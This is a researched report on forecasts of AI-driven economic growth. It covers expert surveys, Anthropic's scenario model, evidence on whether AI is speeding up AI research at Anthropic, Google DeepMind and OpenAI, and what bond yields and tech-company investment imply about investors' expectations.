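If A and B both used the average of their growth figures, 7.6% with rapid AI progress and 2.2% without it, A's overall forecast would still be about 4.4% and B's about 2.8%. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. If both knew whether progress would be rapid, only their disagreement about the economy would remain, and their forecasts would differ by 2 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.4 points without it.

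A variance decomposition does this for a whole group of forecasters. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, and includes each forecaster's own uncertainty as well as the differences between forecasters. In this example from Karger and colleagues, disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about the economy for 3%. The rest is the forecasters' own uncertainty.

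The economists' real answers showed the opposite pattern.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% | 80.3% |

The other groups' answers had the same pattern, and two simpler comparisons support it. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest. A separate expert panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

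### Whether the result covers forecasts of explosive growth

The 0.3% is small partly because economists think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so their differences over how likely it is barely affect their growth forecasts. If they all expected rapid progress to bring 15% growth, the same differences would produce well over a hundred times as much variance and would outweigh their disagreement about the economy.

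Karger and colleagues also capped forecasts of growth at 10% a year when they pooled the answers, so that a few extreme ones would not dominate. A forecast of 30% therefore counted as 10%. The cap is reasonable for describing typical experts, but it removes most of the disagreement with anyone who expects explosive growth.

Respondents may also have pictured different AI under the same label. One could take "rapid" to mean AI slightly better than people and another AI far beyond them, and the decomposition would count the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written reasons mostly described similar AI. When respondents departed from the descriptions, they usually assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

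The 121 economists and AI experts surveyed were about 2.5% of those invited, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little, but the weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who accept an eight-hour survey and people who decline it.

By the economists' own figures, the typical economist's growth forecast for 2025–29 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3% if they became certain of rapid AI progress. If they still gave rapid progress a 14% chance but expected it to bring 30% growth, their average forecast would be about 6%. Only both changes together would produce a forecast of explosive growth, at 30%. Economists therefore seem to disagree with one another mostly about the economy, but with someone like Aschenbrenner they also disagree about AI's abilities.

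### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's economic model calculates growth from stated assumptions instead of asking for it. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others, such as construction. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. The effect on productivity is roughly:

TFP gain = 0.6 × m × d × a

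- 0.6 is labour's share of income.
- m is the share of all human tasks that AI can affect.
- d is the share of those tasks for which people actually use it.
- a is the productivity gain on each task, as a natural logarithm.

In the substantial scenario, the gain by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more because AI makes investment more profitable, so businesses add machines and computers. The model also depends on assumptions about how much work AI does outright, how many new human tasks appear, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

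| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use on those tasks (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's tasks it does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
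| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 30% of tasks in the extreme scenario is almost half of today's cognitive work. The 15.4% growth rate is continuously compounded, which is equivalent to 16.6% a year. Capital owners receive nearly all of the extra income, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

The TFP gain is about twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Differences in AI's abilities (its reach and the gain on each task) account for a factor of almost seven, and wider adoption accounts for a factor of three. Abilities matter more than adoption in this model only because the team chose a wider range for them. The model can show what follows from each set of assumptions, but it can't be used to determine which set is right. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that current data cannot rule out any of them.

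The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also cannot produce a singularity driven by research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research grows in line with GDP and new ideas do not make AI better. Any recursive self-improvement has to be included in the assumed gain on each task. The model is therefore not evidence against a software intelligence explosion, and Korinek and colleagues call its research effects a likely lower bound.

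Anthropic, which published the work, sells AI and based some of the starting values on how people use its own Claude models. Those values affect the results less than the assumptions for 2030 do, and anyone can change those assumptions in the scenario explorer on Anthropic's website.

### What US adults expect

Anthropic also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults, which the polling company Morning Consult ran in August 2026. It asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Of the respondents, 24% said AI could already build and maintain a software product, and 52% expected it to run a small online business without employees by 2030. A Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was expected by 39%, while 40% said AI would never make one.

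The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Korinek and colleagues calculated growth by putting each person's answers into the model, so respondents did not have to forecast it themselves. Among the 3,259 people who had answered every question the model needed, the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to January 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

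That corresponds to average growth of about 3.7% over the five years to January 2030, compared with the public's direct forecast of 2.4% in the Karger survey. The samples and dates differ, but the gap suggests that people do not turn their expectations about AI into growth forecasts the way the model does.

The result also depends on how much work the eight tasks represent. In the model, six of them make up 71% of cognitive work. But in the survey, the median respondent in a cognitive job expected AI to be able to do tasks that take up only 27% of their own working hours. With that figure, AI would affect about 17% of all tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

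### Why one study gives 3.5% and the other 15%

AI is at least as capable in the Karger survey's rapid scenario as in Anthropic's extreme one, yet economists expect growth of 3.5% and Anthropic's model gives 15%. Part of the gap comes from comparing different periods. The 3.5% is an average for 2045–49, while the 15% is for the last and fastest year in the model. Over similar periods, the economists' figure is 3.3% for 2025–29, and growth in the extreme scenario averages about 8% over the five years to January 2030.

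The forecast also depends on the supply of capital. In the model, a 1% rise in the return on capital increases the capital stock by 3%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than this. They chose this assumption because investors around the world can pay for computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build. If the capital stock grew by 1% for each 1% rise in the return, GDP in 2030 would be 21% rather than 32% above the path without AI, and average growth would be about 6%.

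Most of the remaining gap comes from how businesses use AI. In the rapid scenario, economists expected AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030, not far below the 30% of tasks in the extreme scenario. But assistance usually saves much less labour than replacement. Suppose AI is involved in 24% of tasks, does half of them outright and raises productivity by 35% on each, as in the modest scenario. With the lower supply of capital, the model's equations then give average growth of about 3.7%.

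| Step | Yearly US growth |
|---|---|
| Extreme scenario, year to January 2030 | 15.4% |
| Extreme scenario, average over five years | about 8% |
| With a lower supply of capital as well | about 6% |
| With AI mostly assisting workers as well | about 3.7% |
| Economists' forecast for 2025–29 if progress is rapid | 3.3% |

The calculation is rough, because an hour of work with AI's help is not the same as a task done with AI. But it shows that the model can come close to the economists' forecast even with AI's abilities unchanged. The disagreement between these two studies is mostly about the economy, which is also what Karger and colleagues found about disagreement among economists.

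The small remaining gap could come from the difference between judgement and a model. Economists could be allowing for wars, ageing and political instability, which the model leaves out. They could also be keeping their forecasts too close to past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical growth figures shown in the survey may have encouraged this. A model isn't drawn towards past growth in this way, but it produces a growth rate even from unlikely assumptions.

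The economists' forecast is more surprising because the rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, while the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth without any advance in robotics. The economists must therefore expect businesses to be slow to use capable robots as well as capable software. That is plausible for 2030, when few such robots could have been built, but harder to defend for 2045–49, when businesses would have had at least fifteen years to build and install them.

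## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies now use AI throughout their own research, so the case for self-acceleration no longer has to rest on models alone. People often confuse four claims about what is happening:

- AI writes much of the code at AI companies.
- Researchers get more done because of AI.
- AI progress has sped up as a result.
- The speed-up feeds itself.

Only the last of these is the feedback loop that could cause an intelligence explosion. Evidence for one claim may be weak evidence for the next. For example, a company could produce twice as much code but use the time saved to review it, or run twice as many experiments but learn half as much from each.

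### More code and faster researchers

AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The typical engineer at Anthropic now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

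The true gain depends on how much of a researcher's work is coding and how easily coding can substitute for the rest, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution (σ). If coding is a third of the work and σ is 1, eight times as much code doubles the researcher's output. If σ is 0.5, output rises by only 41%. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic. But in March 2026 METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

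Anthropic's staff put the gain much higher. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

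Such impressions can be badly wrong. METR reported that software developers in its controlled trial in early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. That result is too old to measure current AI, but it still shows that self-reports can be unreliable. METR repeated the trial with tools from late 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. That problem gets worse as AI improves, and neither trial covers the agents of late 2026.

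### The rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Faster researchers matter to the growth debate only if AI improves faster as a result. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at 158.6. That rise of about 15 points a year is close to the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so the pace since March was about 23 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards, so the jump is not limited to one company.

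Eight months is a short period, and a calculation that ends on a record score will tend to make progress look fast. The index has also sped up before for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and more computing power to run each model. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. It used a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their training on that kind of work. A similar change of method could explain some of the rise in 2026.

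### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining unreleased models and interviewing staff. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 when other uncertainties are included, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

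METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to AI, though with much less confidence. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. This is much less than the twelvefold gain that staff reported. People still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant.

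There are several reasons to doubt the 1.9 estimate. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks that are easy to grade. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test, and it was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no change in the underlying rate.

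Outsiders also cannot check whether AI caused the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes would give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, although Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and so might have had a reason to exaggerate it (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

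Results on well-defined tasks may also carry over poorly to ordinary research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew from June to October, but far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's time horizons would imply. This slower growth is a good reason not to read benchmark gains as equal gains in research.

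### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

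At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's role in improving its successors was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). His account and the October finding may partly describe different periods, since Google released another model, Neon, in November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves*. Kavukcuoglu also used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that assists with development, which can happen without progress speeding up. The October finding is the better evidence for the period it covers, because it rests on a measured trend, while press reports of the interview give no figures for the size of the effect.

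### OpenAI's pretraining record

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to reason and follow instructions. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which, in natural logarithms, means its predictions were as uncertain as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A recent model that produced major mathematical results scored about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens.

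Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old one. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70.

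This does not mean that AI has been improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of the earlier progress. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, but had almost the same loss (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The sevenfold figure therefore compares the recent pace with a period when pretraining had almost stalled. Loss fell by about 0.08 in the at most fifteen months between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and the recent pace is at most about two and a half times as fast.

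In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that the curve could have bent around March 2026 without help from AI. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated human research and used computing power it already had, loss would have dropped sharply anyway.

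Better data could have contributed too. Because the test consists of OpenAI's own code, training on more code of that kind would lower the loss without improving the model's general ability as much. Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the published figures do not correct for this, longer tokens would have raised the loss of later models and hidden some progress in the slow period.

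OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI can see the causes directly and argues elsewhere in the same post that AI may soon transform pretraining research, so its modest estimate of AI's role deserves weight. The loss record is good evidence that pretraining has sped up, but it gives little reason to think AI is the main cause.

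### Whether chips limit AI research

Even a very large workforce of AI researchers would need chips to test its ideas. This is the main objection to the claim that automating research would greatly speed it up. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments, and AI multiplies the labour a thousandfold while the computing power stays the same. The speedup then depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Research goes at most twice as fast if σ is 0.5, 32 times as fast if σ is 1, and about 270 times as fast if σ is 2.

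Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips and researchers appeared to be substitutes (σ above 1) in the version of their model that counted all research computing power alike, but complements (σ below 1) in the version that allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models.

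A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. This implies a σ of 2, meaning that companies very readily replace labour with computing power. But suppose the largest training runs have also become a hundred times bigger. Each full-size experiment then costs ten times as much relative to pay, yet companies run as many per researcher as before, which implies a σ of zero.

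Which version is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Where they can, AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, and more efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But some methods work only at large scale, and testing those would still take a lot of computing power. Data from four companies are not enough to show how common each case is, and in those years no company's research labour grew a thousandfold while its stock of chips stayed the same.

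METR's findings at Anthropic do not settle the question either. If AI had made researchers twelve times as productive, with σ at 0.5 and fixed computing power, research would speed up about 1.85 times, close to METR's 1.9. But a productivity gain of only 3.6 times would have about the same effect with σ at 1. Without a reliable measure of how much more work researchers are doing, nobody can tell a large gain held back by chips from a smaller gain that chips hardly limit. METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or a lack of new methods would prevent further progress over the next year, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

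### What a self-feeding loop would look like

Suppose the best score on a capability index rises by 14 points a year, and AI then doubles that pace. If this is a one-off boost, the score continues to rise by 28 points a year. If there is a feedback loop, in which each better model speeds up work on the next, the pace keeps increasing. In a weak loop, each increase is smaller than the last and the pace levels off.

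| Points gained | One-off boost | Loop that fades | Loop that strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| First year of faster progress | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Second year | 28 | 35 | 56 |
| Third year | 28 | 38.5 | 112 |

In the fading loop, each increase is half the previous one, so the pace never exceeds 42 points a year. Each increase in the strengthening loop is twice the previous one. All three paths are the same in the first year, which is roughly how long Anthropic's acceleration has lasted, so even a well-measured doubling of the pace cannot show which path the company is on.

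Evidence for a loop would require AI progress to keep speeding up from one generation of models to the next while spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before. AI's contribution would also have to grow with each generation, and there are early signs that it is growing. METR thinks AI's part in Anthropic's acceleration has been increasing, and OpenAI mentions design contributions from AI only for its latest models. But a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts recent models well below the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration.

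The loss curve will eventually flatten even if models keep improving quickly, because some of any text is unpredictable and loss cannot fall below an unknown minimum. A second sharp downward bend would be more informative than this flattening. OpenAI could apply its two-year backlog of human research only once, so if loss began to fall faster again in 2027 without a matching surge in computing power, the backlog could not explain it.

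## What interest rates and investment reveal about expectations

Financial markets give evidence on what investors expect AI to do to the economy. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years, or to be dead by then, have little reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. If most investors expected explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should therefore be high.

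### What the formula implies

Economists often write the argument as:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + γ × expected growth

Growth here means growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Suppose γ is 1, impatience is 1% a year and nobody expects extinction. The real interest rate is then 3% if people expect growth of 2%, and 31% if they expect growth of 30%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add one percentage point to either rate.

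If people see a 10% chance of 30% growth and otherwise expect 2%, average expected growth is 4.8% and the formula gives an interest rate of 5.8%. That is too high, because savers also have to plan for the likely case in which growth stays at 2%. Allowing for this lowers the one-year rate to 5.3% and lowers long-term rates much more. Thirty years of 30% growth would make people about 2,600 times richer, so a bond's repayment would be worth almost nothing to them. But a 10% chance of that outcome can lower the bond's value today by at most a tenth, which over thirty years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate.

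| Chance that growth jumps to 30% now and stays there | One-year real rate | Ten-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would also add about 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year rate. Long-term rates can therefore show that investors are not close to certain of either outcome, but they are a poor guide to whether investors see a 10% chance of it or none.

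Uncertainty can even push rates below their usual level. Suppose people think AI is equally likely to raise or lower their consumption ten years from now by 30%. Their expected consumption is unchanged, but a dollar gains more value in the bad case than it loses in the good case, so people save more. With γ at 1, this would lower the ten-year rate by about one percentage point.

### Growth and real rates across countries

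Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested whether real rates and growth move together in practice. They used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates over ten, fifteen or twenty years were higher, growth over the same period also tended to be higher. They found similar results for 89 countries when they calculated real rates from professional forecasts of inflation. Earlier studies had found a weak or negative link, but many of them looked at short-term rates. The June 2026 version of the paper still finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

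The bond data are more limited than they look. The American series starts in 1999 and the growth figures end in 2022, so only four starting years have a full twenty years of growth to compare, and those periods overlap almost completely. The data also include no country growing anywhere near 30% a year, so the link between interest rates and growth might be different when growth is that fast.

In a forum post from January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, and that either it was further away or investors were wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) makes a similar argument from the one-year real rate, which was 1.2% in May 2023. But a one-year loan ends long before 2043, so its rate is almost no evidence about AI that arrives in the 2030s. The thirty-year real rate, which was 1.6%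 at the time, is better evidence.

That rate had risen to 2.75% by March 31, 2026, when Basil Halperin discussed it on a podcast (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). He called it the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what he would expect if investors shared the views common in San Francisco. He thinks interest rates are evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them. He also thinks explosive growth is quite possible in the longer run if AI comes close to automating all work.

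The table suggests a weaker conclusion, since a rate within historical norms is compatible with a good deal of belief in transformative AI. If AI had caused the whole rise from 1.6% to 2.75%, investors' combined probability of extinction or explosive growth in the next couple of decades could have gone from zero to about 29%. AI probably did not cause all of it, and Halperin attributes much of the increase in rates since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation.

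### Bond yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi (July 2026 version) looked directly for the effect of AI news on US government bonds around 30 dates, from November 2022 to December 2025, when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when bond prices rise.

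Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern. The decline usually began during the three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had some of the models. Andrews had expected any effect to be a rise in growth expectations, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising" (MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*).

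A comparison with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates tested whether chance could explain the result. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce changes this large about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure rises to 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 where the date moved closer.

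The results do not depend on any single release, but removing certain sets of two or three makes the results statistically insignificant. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, and the longer windows add up to more than twice as many trading days as the whole period contains, so the analysis has to divide many of the same movements in yields among several releases.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, since news about it moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. It is less clear what investors expect, because yields fell after AI releases, while the simple formula predicts that expectations of faster growth would raise them. In a standard model with γ at 2, the fall implies either that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or that it lowered the yearly probability of an extreme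 outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 percentage points.

Over 30 releases, these effects add up to 1.47 percentage points of growth or 2.93 percentage points of yearly probability, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. The probability could only have fallen by 2.93 points if it was at least that high in late 2022. Under the formula, a probability that high would by itself have pushed real rates well above the 1.6% that thirty-year bonds paid a few months later.

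### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth, if the gains go mainly to people who own shares. Savers who rely on wages and hold safe bonds might expect to become poorer and so save more. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026)). In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise instead, because households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more of its labour, and people compete to build up wealth beforehand. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether expectations of transformative AI should raise or lower rates.

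Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other explanations. One, from Ricardo Caballero, is that AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of the gain. The other, from Howard Kung and co-authors, is that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. The evidence for the second is weak, because the price of insurance against a US default barely changed around the time of the releases.

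The asset manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for tying up money for a long time. It suggests that AI increases demand for safe assets because people save as a precaution and because government finances may improve. If so, much of the fall in yields does not reflect lower expectations of growth.

AI releases cannot account for the overall rise in real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four daily estimates during three-day windows around each type of news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35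 percentage points around AI releases. News about government budgets explained only about 20% of the rise, which they call a puzzle, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it.

This supports Andrews and Farboodi's finding, though not independently, since Christensen and Rudebusch use the same approach to dating AI news. Three-day windows also miss gradual effects. Neuberger Berman's *CIO Weekly Perspectives*, a note from another asset manager, attributes the rise in real yields during 2026 to spending on AI infrastructure on top of heavy government borrowing. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete for savings every month, not only when a new model comes out. If that is the main cause, AI is raising interest rates through current construction, whatever investors believe about growth in the 2030s.

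### What technology companies' spending implies

Companies' spending points to much higher expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital investment rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

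The method is to ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. Servers last about four years, so $155 billion a year would maintain equipment worth $620 billion. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity. If productivity is multiplied by m, they have to replace a quarter of the old equipment, expand the stock to m times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so:

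620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) = 2,452

This gives an m of about 2.7. Because AI was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, making that sector 2.7 times as productive raises GDP by 5.4% by 2030. That is still about five times the GDP gain that Acemoglu expects over ten years.

To model higher growth, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a further jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

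| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | Total GDP gain by 2030 | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 2.6 points |
| "Singularity" | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 6.8 points |

(The last column compounds the gain over seven years. Wachter and Wachter divide the total by seven, which gives 8.3 points for the last scenario.) Even the scenario they call a singularity falls far short of explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate it from what companies do, so the spending figures support only the moderate scenario.

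They also expect growth of about 7% a year in the very long run, once AI makes up most of the economy, based on share prices. Dividends on large US companies are about 1% of the share price, so if investors require a return of 8%, dividends have to grow by 7% a year to provide the rest. A required return of 7% would lower the growth figure to 6%. Companies also return money by buying back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits, so 7% is probably too high a forecast for the economy.

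Heavy spending is also weaker evidence of productivity than the calculation assumes, because managers may be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than customers would soon need. Competition can also lead to overbuilding if each company invests as though it will win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor, though at most one can be. They still get multiples from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which show how much success each company needs.

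### How bonds and company spending can disagree

High spending and modest interest rates are compatible if growth is uncertain. In Wachter and Wachter's model, growth comes in rare jumps, with a 4% chance each year after 2030, and savers have to prepare for the many years without one. Even when AI dominates the economy, the safe real rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2% when γ is 3. They calculate that safer government debt could offset a further 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise. The extra return over safe bonds on shares, which gain most from a jump, would have to increase by about three percentage points.

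Companies can also justify large investments without expecting explosive growth. A company that earns $200 billion a year by taking over work that other businesses now do may profit handsomely while adding much less than $200 billion to GDP. Halperin thinks a boom like that of the late 1990s is plausible, with AI companies' revenue growing very fast while economic growth never comes close to 30%.

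### When market prices are poor evidence

Traders correct a mistaken price only if they can profit from doing so. Suppose a few of them correctly expect explosive growth in 2035 and bet that long-term rates will rise. If nobody else changes their mind until 2035, the bet ties up money for years and pays off when extra money hardly matters. If the traders expect extinction instead, the bet may never pay off. They would do better to spend more now, but a few people's spending barely affects interest rates.

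Betting against long-term bonds works much better if other investors also come to expect explosive growth early. When the real yield on a thirty-year bond with a single final payment rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about a quarter, and anyone who bet against it gains at once. So the lack of a profitable trade is a good explanation for low rates only if belief in explosive growth would spread very late. Profits would not prove the forecast right, because someone who bet against thirty-year inflation-linked bonds in May 2023 would probably have made money by March 2026, whether or not AI had anything to do with it.

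Prices also weight opinions by wealth rather than knowledge. If people with 5% of the world's savings were certain of explosive growth and stopped lending, the other 95% could still keep rates low. The best-informed people may be a small group, since much of the evidence on how fast AI is advancing comes from unreleased models.

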